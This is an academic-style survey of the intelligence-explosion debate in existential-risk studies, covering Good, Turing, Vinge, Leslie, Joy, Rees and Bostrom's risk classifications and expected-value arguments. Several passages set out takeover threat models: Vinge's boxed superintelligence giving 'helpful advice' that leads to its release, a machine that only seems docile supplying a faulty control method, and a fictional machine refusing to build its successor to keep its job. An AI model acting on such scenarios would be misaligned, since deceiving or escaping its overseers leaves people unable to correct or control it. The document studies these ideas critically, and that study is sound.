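# The intelligence-explosion debate in academic work on existential and global catastrophic risk

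## What an intelligence explosion and an existential risk are

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence caused by AI systems improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists have disputed for more than two decades whether an intelligence explosion would pose an existential risk. Much of the dispute took place in existential risk studies, a small academic field that studies extinction-scale dangers of every kind as one class. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) dates the field's beginning to 2002.

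In September 2026, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026) urged policymakers, including heads of government, to prepare for an intelligence explosion. Its 22 signatories came from universities and leading AI companies. One day earlier, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) had published a sceptic's view, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

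### The feedback loop

Designing an AI system is intellectual work. Researchers think of a better training method, write the code for it, run an experiment, read the results and try again. Suppose that an AI system learns to do all this as well as the people who built it. It can then help to build a successor somewhat better than itself. The successor is, among other things, a better AI researcher, so it can build something better again, and perhaps sooner. The name for this repeated process is recursive self-improvement. ("Self" is a little loose. No system has to rewrite itself; one that trains its own replacement closes the loop just as well.)

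Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes the classic intelligence explosion as a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms, the training data and the enhancements that developers add after training. The number of researchers matters as well as their skill. Only thousands of people do frontier AI research today, but developers can run copies of an AI system in parallel, and Chan and colleagues think automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers.

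A loop of this kind does not have to lead to an explosion. Suppose, for illustration, that capability can be measured on a scale where doubling makes sense, and that human researchers working alone need twelve months to double the capability of the best system. AI assistance might cut this to four months and no further, perhaps because people still do the slowest steps, or because improvements get harder to find about as fast as the AI gets better at finding them. Ten doublings, which multiply capability roughly a thousandfold, would then take 40 months instead of ten years, but the doubling time would stay at four months instead of continuing to shrink.

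If each system finds the next doubling in half the time its predecessor needed (twelve months, then six, then three), ten doublings take just under two years, and the tenth takes less than a day. In practice, a shortage of chips or electricity, or the time needed to run experiments, would end this acceleration at some point, and much depends on how far it has gone by then. Progress can also slow down even while AI is building AI. If improvements become harder to find faster than the AI improves, so that each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, ten doublings take about 113 years.

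Only the accelerating case is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, but authors define the term differently. Forethought applies it to a loop that makes AI progress "very fast". Chan and colleagues use it for years of AI progress compressed into months or less. A 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, used a broader definition, a feedback loop that makes technological progress in general more than ten times faster in under five years. A case can meet one of these definitions but not another. A steady twelvefold speed-up would compress years of AI progress into months with no acceleration after the initial jump. AI software might also advance quickly while medicine and manufacturing, which have to wait for trials and factories, moved much more slowly.

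### Superintelligence and alignment

Superintelligence usually means a system much more capable than the best humans in practically every intellectual field. An intelligence explosion might produce one, though the self-improvement loop could also run out of further improvements before then.

Alignment, which means making an AI system act on the values or intentions of the people it should serve, is a separate matter from the speed of AI progress. Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion could bring unprecedented breakthroughs in science and industry, so it is not catastrophic by definition. Much depends on what the resulting systems do with their abilities and on who directs them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, argues that societies would face a disorienting range of other developments even if the systems did as their makers intended, and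 that people cannot always leave the resulting problems for later AI systems to solve.

### Global catastrophic risk and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which covers asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) say that the term "lacks a sharp definition". They consider an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage too small to count, but they would count an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, even if some region escapes it. They deliberately leave the range in between vague. By this measure global catastrophes are not rare, since the Black Death, the 1918 influenza, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward all qualify.

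None of these was an existential catastrophe. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-edited that volume, had published the standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). It defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Permanence separates existential risks from other global catastrophic risks. A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, would be horrific, but humanity could eventually recover, so Bostrom counts neither. He also leaves out a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which could well kill more than 10 million people and would then be a global catastrophe by the 2008 markers. A comet big enough to destroy the species would count, and so would a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it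 killed no one, because the definition covers lost potential as well as lost lives. All-out nuclear war is a borderline case, which Bostrom includes because nobody can be sure humanity would survive it.

Bostrom's main reason for treating these risks separately is practical. People learned to cope with epidemics and industrial accidents by living through them and changing their habits. An existential catastrophe would leave no chance to apply the lesson, so people have to take precautions beforehand, relying on foresight alone. His moral reason, that the loss includes the welfare of everyone who would have lived later, is more open to dispute. Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledge that how much worse this makes an existential catastrophe depends heavily on the weight one gives to people who do not yet exist and may never exist.

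Authors in the field often compare risks of such different sizes by expected value, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Baum (2009), reviewing the 2008 volume, points out that even an improbable global catastrophe may be a substantial risk by this measure. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills all of the roughly 8 billion people alive amounts to 8 million expected deaths, compared with one million for a one-in-ten chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million. Counting future generations makes the gap far larger.

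But the result is only as reliable as the probability used. If the probability is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the expected deaths fall from 8 million to 8,000, fewer than in the earthquake that Bostrom and Cirkovic thought too small to count as a global catastrophe. If nobody has grounds for preferring one probability to the other, the multiplication does not settle much.

### Asteroids and nuclear winter

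Scientists were studying global catastrophes well before 2002. On two of their subjects, they made a good case by identifying a hazard, tracing a physical chain from it to mass death, and looking for evidence of how likely the chain was to start.

In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid impact had killed off the dinosaurs (apart from the birds). The impact threw dust into the stratosphere, the dust blocked the sunlight, and photosynthesis faltered. According to Beard and Torres, many scientists in the late 1980s were still unsure whether sudden mass extinctions had happened or whether gaps in the fossil record only made it look as if they had. The identification of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico in 1990 largely ended that doubt.

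Astronomers can also estimate the probability of an impact by counting past impacts from their craters and surveying the asteroids that pose no threat. Bostrom and Cirkovic judge that hard evidence constrains these estimates fairly strongly. In their example, the record shows one impact every thousand years on average, with no trend, so the chance of an impact next year is about 0.1%.

The nuclear winter hypothesis of the early 1980s described a similar chain of events, starting with burning cities. Their soot would rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight, harvests would fail across the world, and vast numbers of people who had survived the bombs would starve. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled this in *Science*. Beard and Bronson (2023) recount in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* that the Alvarez hypothesis had made the idea easier to believe. The evidence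 for each step was weaker, however. Contemporaries thought the models primitive, and scientists still disagree about how far a limited nuclear war would cool the planet.

The chance of the war itself was even harder to estimate, since there is no long record of nuclear wars to average. Beard and Bronson mention a 2013 study that put the odds of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 at 61%, but add that it is probably too early to say what the odds were. The nuclear winter hypothesis influenced policy anyway. Beard and Bronson credit the work of Sagan and his colleagues with helping to inspire a Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests in 1985 and to keep arms negotiations going.

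Nuclear winter is therefore a fairer standard for AI than asteroid impacts, because it would be unreasonable to demand a frequency for something that has never happened. Nuclear winter researchers had no frequency either, but they had a mechanism that other scientists could check step by step. An earlier worry, about a technology that did not yet exist, could also be checked this way. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, wondered whether the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Although they had no precedent, they could use physics to assess the possibility, and they soon dismissed it.

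Beard and Torres call this method the "etiological approach". Researchers trace the path from trigger to disaster, then look for a step they can block. Beard and Torres caution that the approach works only where few paths lead to the disaster and researchers can model those paths simply enough to find remedies.

### What the comparison asks of AI

Applied to AI, the same standard raises three questions: what harm would follow, by what route, and how likely is it?

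The proposed harms vary widely. Chan and colleagues list AI-enabled pandemics, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, large-scale disruption of labour markets, conflict between states over a decisive lead in AI, and superintelligent systems that irreversibly escape human control. According to Jeong (2026), in a report for the Korean outlet iNews24, they name human extinction as the most extreme result of losing control. Most of these harms could be global catastrophes. Labour disruption, however bad, is hard to see as an existential catastrophe, and evidence that it is coming would not support a claim about extinction.

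The route is harder to trace than for an asteroid. Recursive self-improvement explains how a system might become extremely capable in a short time, but it does not explain why that capability would kill anybody. Soot blocks sunlight whatever anyone intends. The effects of an AI system depend on the goals it acts on, on who controls it and on what people connect it to, and a capable system might also work around precautions, which no asteroid does. An argument that runs from an intelligence explosion to extinction has to supply these further links. (There are also arguments for AI catastrophe that leave the explosion out altogether.)

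Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so its likelihood can't be estimated from past frequency. Bostrom and Cirkovic accept that the analysis of many large risks has to rest on plausibility arguments, analogies and subjective judgement, and they argue that studying only the measurable risks would mean ignoring many of the largest. That is a good reason to study AI, but it doesn't support any particular probability. There is now some direct evidence about whether the loop has started. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems did 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months before. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warns that such evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It is also much weaker evidence about whether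 the loop will accelerate or fizzle out. The debate over AI as an existential risk depends on how far each of the three questions can be answered.

Most attempts to explain how an intelligence explosion could lead to existential catastrophe appear in a handful of publications. Good's 1965 paper set out the loop in which machines design better machines, and Bostrom's 2002 paper included superintelligence in a list of dangers alongside nuclear war. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter in the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* brought the argument to readers who knew about pandemics and asteroids, and the economist Robin Hanson responded to him. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers laid out the reasoning as premises that other philosophers could dispute one at a time. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) tried to explain how an explosion could lead to catastrophe by arguing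 from the goals that a superintelligent system might have, and the joint paper of September 2026 drew on data from inside AI companies. These works matter more here than the many popular treatments because other scholars built on them or published objections, which are often the quickest way to find the weak premise. Numerical estimates and mathematical models belong beside them as attempts to work out how likely an explosion or a catastrophe is, and how fast the loop could run.

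## I. J. Good's 1965 paper and the early warnings, 1951 to 2003

The best-known statement of the intelligence explosion is a single paragraph in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper of more than fifty pages that is mostly about the brain. Good was a British statistician who had worked with the computing pioneer Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. He wanted to explain how brains store memories and meanings because he thought the designers of intelligent machines would need to know.

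### Good's argument

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Written out in steps, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine will therefore be better at designing machines than any person.
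4. It will design a machine better than itself, which will design a better one again, and the gains will stay large from one machine to the next.
5. So there will be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

Good states the second step outright and argues for the first elsewhere in the paper. The third follows from the second and the definition. The conclusion depends most on the fourth, which he never states explicitly. He moves directly from the remark that the machine "could design even better machines" to the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

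It is not unquestionable. The definition compares the machine with any one person, but teams of people design computers, using tools that earlier teams made. A machine could beat every individual engineer and still need a long time to outdo the industry that built it. The gains might also shrink. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages a 5% improvement, the next one 2.5%, and so on. The process can then run for ever, and the machines will never be more than about 21% better than the first. Good needs the gains to hold up, and he gives no reason to expect that they will. (Chalmers made the assumption an explicit premise in 2010.)

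Good considered one way the process might stall, taken from a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. His reply deals with the machine's motive for refusing, but not with the possibility that improvements run out.

The first step is Good's forecast that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. B. V. Bowden, another computer pioneer, had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that one could get ultraintelligence for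 double the cost. He doesn't explain the factor of two, and his estimate leaves out most of what people now debate about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against Good's timing but does not affect the fourth step.

### Survival and docility

Good opens the paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He does not say what people need saving from. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, takes him to mean that problems such as the nuclear arms race, pollution and war had become too hard for people to solve unaided.

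Good addresses safety in half a sentence. He writes that the machine will be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because, if the machine has to supply the method of control, people must rely on its docility before they have any way to ensure it. A machine that only seemed docile could give them a method that did not work.

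Good had some doubts, though. He estimated the machine's value, starting from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. An ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times as much, but he warned that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. He had been blunter in a 1959 IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, where he said that an "explosion" of machine design could lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. That is a fair statement of the alignment problem, and more direct than anything in his 1965 discussion of ultraintelligent machines.

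Most of Good's 1965 paper is about subassemblies. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that neurons that fire together form linked groups, or cell assemblies. Good added smaller groups, the subassemblies, that can stay active below the level of awareness, and he suggested that these hold the meaning of a statement after a person has forgotten its wording. He thought a machine would need something similar to handle language efficiently. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large artificial neural network that learned through reward and punishment, much as a child does. This guess about the technology has aged well, except for the tiny radio transmitters that he thought might connect the artificial neurons. But it doesn't help explain how to keep the machine docile, because although Good could hope that a machine with the right structure would learn what its instructor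 taught, he had no theory of what goals it would then develop.

Late in life, Good changed his mind about the opening sentence of his 1965 paper. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award in 1998, it asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, but Barrat obtained a copy from Good's longtime assistant and quotes it. Good now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over. "He thinks we are lemmings", he wrote of himself. The evidence for the change is good because the words are his own, but "suspects" is a cautious verb, and Barrat, who shares his pessimism, states the change more strongly. Good had lost confidence in people's ability to hold back, but he gave no new argument about machines.

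### Turing on machines taking control

Good and Turing had talked about intelligent machines during the war, and Turing was the first of the two to speak publicly about their possible consequences. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, he said that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. His account does not include machines designing better machines, so it describes a takeover without an intelligence explosion.

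It is hard to say how seriously Turing meant these remarks. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, from Oxford University Press, presents them as mockery of newspapers, some of which were warning that humans might become extinct, the "victims of their own brain products". Turing did cite Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*, and he compared the danger with that of being overtaken by the pig or the rat. But he may have been joking about something he believed. In another 1951 broadcast he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. His remarks are therefore weak evidence that he was giving an urgent warning, and not much better evidence that he dismissed the idea.

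### What Vinge added

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a runaway of this kind in equations in 1985. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, reached more people. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 1983 column in *Omni* magazine as his first printed piece on the subject. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He called the event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working.

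Vinge quoted Good's paragraph and complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". This is fair to the 1965 paper but less fair to the IBM lecture. Vinge first made explicit the acceleration that Good had left to the word "explosion". He saw no reason why the new intelligences should not create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". By analogy, he argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster, and that machines would run such simulations faster still. The analogy makes a large speed-up easier to imagine, but each of its steps involves a new way of solving problems, so it gives no reason to think that improving the same kind of machine would keep producing speed-ups.

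Vinge's arguments about control are stronger. He denied that an ultraintelligent machine would be anyone's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines, or building rules into them, so that people could use their results safely. Vinge answered the first proposal by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about 32 seconds of the jailers' time, and Vinge argued that over some years of such thought the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. He also expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competitors would prefer a version without them.

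Vinge also argued that the economic and military advantages of automation are so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Good adopted the same reasoning in 1998. Vinge treated it as close to a law of nature and offered no historical case. Rivals do sometimes hold back, at least for a while, as the Soviet Union did with its 1985 moratorium on nuclear tests.

Vinge also wrote that "the physical extinction of the human race is one possibility", and perhaps not the scariest, given the ways humans treat animals. Here, as he admitted about the aftermath in general, he had only analogies. Humans have wiped out some species, farmed others and ignored most, so the comparison allows almost any outcome. Vinge did not say what goals a superhuman machine would have, or why pursuing them would involve killing people.

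Vinge said what would count against his prediction. He would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he also described a world in which it never came. In that world, single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, so the hardware of 1992 could be as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the growing complexity of chip design, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

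### The first books on threats to humanity

In 1996, the philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World*, a survey of how humanity might die out. The electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced its list of risks in his Times Higher Education review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). "Disasters connected with computers" come fourth among the often overlooked man-made risks, after unwillingness to rear children, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

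*The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996), an essay that accompanied the book, expands on the computer entry. Leslie notes that computers help to control nuclear weapons, and that they run information systems that might break down catastrophically. He also says that AI researchers often expected computers to overtake humans in the coming century, and that several thought it might be good if computers replaced everyone. He objects that computers, however clever, may never be conscious, in which case nobody would be left with a life worth living. The danger he describes comes largely from people who would choose replacement, although he remarks that the computers "might soon be working towards it themselves". He does not discuss Good's feedback loop in the essay.

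Leslie's first guess was a 5% risk of human extinction within five centuries, and he raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised. Roughly one in ten of all the humans ever born is alive now. If humanity ends soon, people living today hold an ordinary place in human history, but if it lasts for many more centuries, perhaps only one human in 10,000 will have lived at a time like this. People today should hesitate to think themselves so unusual, the argument goes, and so should raise their estimate of early extinction. Applying Bayes' theorem mechanically to those figures would turn 5% into about 98%. Leslie's 40% is therefore heavily discounted, and he shows no calculation for the discount. In the book he put the risk at about 30%, and Bracewell complained that he had merely reported what he felt "inclined to say" instead of combining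 the separate risks as an actuary would. The figure is of little use for assessing AI, because the doomsday argument raises the probability of extinction from every cause at once and so cannot show that computers are more dangerous than asteroids.

Four years later, Joy (2000) brought the danger from intelligent machines to a much larger audience with *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* magazine. Bill Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and worried that all three could produce things that copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but one robot can become many. Copying differs from self-improvement, since a million copies of a machine may be no cleverer than the original. Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec,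 who expected that in a completely free market robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live.

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. He recalls in *How soon will robots take over the world?* that he had put a question mark after the title and his publisher removed it. The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, mentions super-intelligent robots among his dangers, along with engineered organisms and self-reproducing nanomachines. Biotechnology worried him most. According to New York Press, he bet $1,000 in 2002 that bioterror or a biological accident would kill a million people in a single event by 2020.

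Rees was much more sceptical of the Singularity. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, quote him as placing Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond)" of "the visionary fringe". He also compared belief in a coming Singularity with belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven. One can consistently think superintelligent robots dangerous without believing that a runaway is close, or that it will happen at all. Burden and colleagues consider his scepticism reasonable, since the early authors had neither a formal framework nor observations to support such large claims.

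### What the early warnings lacked

Neither Good nor Vinge explained how the loop would lead to people dying. Good had written that humans might become redundant, and Vinge had compared their position to that of rabbits. Explanations based on a superintelligent machine's goals were only beginning to appear, from Yudkowsky in 2001 and Bostrom in 2002. Moravec had offered an economic mechanism, in which robots outbid people for land and energy. It is debatable whether robots would do so and whether governments would let them, and Moravec himself thought that taxes on robot industries might support humans for a long time. But his mechanism requires only that robots compete better than humans, which they could come to do through a century of ordinary engineering, without the loop.

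The available probabilities did not measure the risk from AI either, let alone the risk from machines that improved themselves. Leslie's 30% was for extinction from any cause over five centuries. *End of the world?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Rees as giving odds of no better than "fifty-fifty" that present civilisation would last until 2100, though humanity could outlive that civilisation. The Independent's reviewer called Rees's figure "pretty much guesswork".

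It was also hardly anyone's job to check the argument. Good, a statistician, had made it in a computing annual, and Vernor Vinge, a novelist, had extended it at an aerospace symposium. Reviewers of Leslie's and Rees's books had only a page or two to assess nuclear war, plague and thinking machines together. Existential risk studies had barely begun, and as late as 2009 Bostrom counted only three serious books and one major paper on existential risks from recent years.

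## Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom put badly programmed superintelligence on a ranked list with nuclear war, engineered disease and asteroids. He presented a draft in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the finished paper in March 2002. He thanked John Leslie for comments and Bill Joy for discussions, so he was building on the earlier warnings, but he complained that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly than about existential risks.

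### The grid and the four classes

Bostrom sorts risks by scope (how many people are in danger) and intensity (how badly they would suffer). He gives an example for five of the six combinations, and the sixth is existential risk.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

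A harm can be terminal without killing anyone. Life imprisonment is terminal for one person, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a whole people, because the victims permanently lose the kind of life they hoped for. The grid doesn't include probability, so a danger can belong in the bottom right-hand cell and still be too unlikely to deserve much attention.

Bostrom then divides existential risks into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

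- A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out intelligent life from Earth.
- In a crunch, people survive but never become "posthuman", Bostrom's word for a society of beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives than people have now.
- In a shriek, a posthuman society does arise, but it achieves only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable.
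- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses the things that people value.

Almost everyone would agree that a bang is a catastrophe, but the other classes depend on a particular ideal of the future. A comfortable world in which technology stalls for ever counts as a crunch, though someone content with ordinary human life might see nothing wrong with it. Beard and Torres describe the field's first phase as openly transhumanist and techno-utopian, and Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp later criticised the field partly for that ideal. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) renamed the classes human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. It also replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", meaning close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. This ideal is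 less exotic, but it still makes a permanent halt in technology a disaster by definition.

### Where superintelligence ranked

The list of bangs begins with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that people are living in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth. The remaining entries, in order, are engineered disease, nanotechnology accidents, something unforeseen, physics experiments, natural disease, asteroids and comets, and runaway global warming.

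Bostrom's entry on superintelligence is only a few sentences long. He imagines that people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and that it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The designers' mistake was to promote a subgoal to a "supergoal". More computing power is a useful means to an answer, but the machine's goals set no limit on how much it should acquire. The example goes further than Good and Vinge by explaining why a machine without malice might kill people. Bostrom assumes, without arguing for it, that great intelligence would give the machine the power to do so.

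Bostrom discusses the intelligence explosion among the shrieks rather than in this entry. His example is an "upload", a human mind copied into a computer. If an enhanced upload set off sudden runaway self-improvement, it could become superhuman while everyone else stayed at roughly human level, and it could then stop anyone from following. The danger in this case is one person's selfishness, not a programming mistake. Bostrom also lists a flawed superintelligence that takes over without necessarily killing everyone, and a small group that uses the first superintelligence to impose its own values. Among the whimpers, he includes competition between fast-copying minds that gradually eliminates whatever people care about. More of the list therefore concerns machine intelligence than its fourth place among the bangs suggests.

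Bostrom ordered the bangs by his own rough estimate of how likely each was to cause extinction, and he offered the order as "a basis for further discussion". He gave no separate probabilities. The evidence behind the entries varies a great deal:

- For asteroids he had a frequency. A body at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which makes the chance about 1 in 5,000 per century, and one big enough to cause extinction would probably have to be larger and so rarer.
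- For engineered disease he had a laboratory accident. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.
- For nanotechnology he had an engineering argument, that self-copying robots would be easier to build than a defence against them and would need no rare material such as plutonium.
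- For superintelligence he had the thought experiment about the calculator.

Asteroids reasonably rank tenth, since the evidence about them, the best for any risk on the list, shows that the risk is small. Superintelligence ranks high more because there was no similar reassuring evidence than because there were signs that disaster was likely. Bostrom later defended this kind of caution with the example of a cave that may hold a hungry lion. If you can't tell whether it does, the cave is unsafe for you. That is a good reason to stay out, but it doesn't help much in deciding which of several unexplored caves is the most dangerous.

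Bostrom also looked for indirect evidence about the total risk. The absence of visible alien civilisations might mean that most civilisations destroy themselves, but it might equally mean that intelligent life seldom evolves, so he drew little from it. Unlike Leslie, he rejected the use of the doomsday argument. He gave his "subjective opinion" that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He gave no time frame or calculation for this figure, so readers cannot work out how much of the 25% comes from AI.

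### Why treat such different dangers as one class

Bostrom groups nuclear war with a misguided machine, despite their physical differences, because the usual ways of managing risk do not work for either. People cannot manage them by trial and error. Existing institutions, moral norms and instincts of fear developed in response to disasters that people survived, so they may be poorly suited to these risks.

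Protection from extinction is also a global public good, so everyone benefits no matter who pays. A country with 5% of the world's population would bear the whole cost of its own safety programme, but its citizens would receive only about 5% of the benefit to people now alive. Governments and markets will probably provide too little protection if left to themselves. Most of the people who could lose from extinction belong to future generations, who can't pay for protection or vote for it.

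These reasons apply to some risks on the list more than others. Bostrom notes that small asteroid impacts help scientists estimate the chance of large ones, and ordinary epidemics give health services some practice for worse ones. For AI, much depends on the speed of takeoff. If systems improve gradually, developers can learn from the failures of weaker ones. A sudden intelligence explosion would remove most of those failures, and AI clearly belongs among the dangers that allow no second attempt only in that case.

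Bostrom thought an existential risk could justify using force against another country, even pre-emptively. His example was a country that refused to regulate nanotechnology when the unregulated technology would very probably destroy the biosphere. Such a policy needs far better evidence than a risk's place in a provisional ranking, because a mistaken war would itself be a catastrophe.

### What a small reduction in risk is worth

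Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, every second's delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should apparently put speeding up technology ahead of almost everything else.

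But delay loses only a small part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so raising the chance of ever settling space by one percentage point is worth a 10-million-year delay. Realistic policies would delay technology by decades at most, so on this reasoning safety matters far more than speed.

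The later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, makes the same case without leaving the Earth:

1. A good life is worth the same whenever somebody lives it, and the values of separate lives add up.
2. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and at least a billion people could live on it at any time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a century each.
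3. Extinction now would lose all of these lives.
4. So the expected value of reducing the risk is the size of the reduction multiplied by 10¹⁶ lives.

Suppose a donor can either save a million people for certain or reduce the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, which is 1 in 100 million. On Bostrom's smaller estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, the reduction would save 100 million expected lives, a hundred times as many as the certain option. The donor should prefer the certain option only if the reduction is smaller than 1 in 10 billion. Bostrom's larger estimate, which allows for space settlement and minds that run on computers, is 10⁵² lives. Even a 1% chance that this estimate is right gives 10⁵⁰ expected lives.

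The multiplication is correct, but nobody can measure a change in extinction risk of 1 in 100 million. If a project is as likely to raise the risk by that much as to lower it, its expected value is zero. Bostrom accepts that the certain option, saving a billion lives, would also change the risk of extinction, for better or worse, and that this indirect effect would almost certainly outweigh the direct benefit. The argument is a strong reason to find out what lowers the risk, but it can't show that any particular piece of AI research does so.

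Bostrom condensed his advice into a rule called Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. A strict follower would choose a 91% chance of a tolerable future over a 90% chance of a splendid one. He presents it only as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims. It differs from the better-known rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, which would give people no reason to reduce the risk of extinction, since extinction remains the worst case whatever they do.

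### AI as a danger and as a protection

Bostrom thought superintelligence could reduce many of the other risks on his list, unlike a defence against asteroids, which addresses only one. A superintelligence could advise governments and speed up work on defences against nanotechnology, shortening the period in which only the weapons existed. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and he counted superintelligence among those to speed up. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

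This conclusion depends on whether waiting makes superintelligence safer. Suppose, for illustration, that building it now carries a 10% chance of extinction, that other risks add 1% per decade, and that a well-behaved superintelligence would end them. Building it now gives a 90% chance of survival. Waiting 50 years adds an almost 5% chance of extinction from the other risks. If alignment research reduces the danger from superintelligence to 4% in that time, the overall chance of survival rises to about 91%, so waiting is slightly better. If research reduces it only to 8%, the chance of survival falls to about 87%, so waiting is worse. Bostrom's remark that people must face the danger eventually doesn't settle whether to wait, because the danger may change in the meantime.

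### Does the argument need total utilitarianism?

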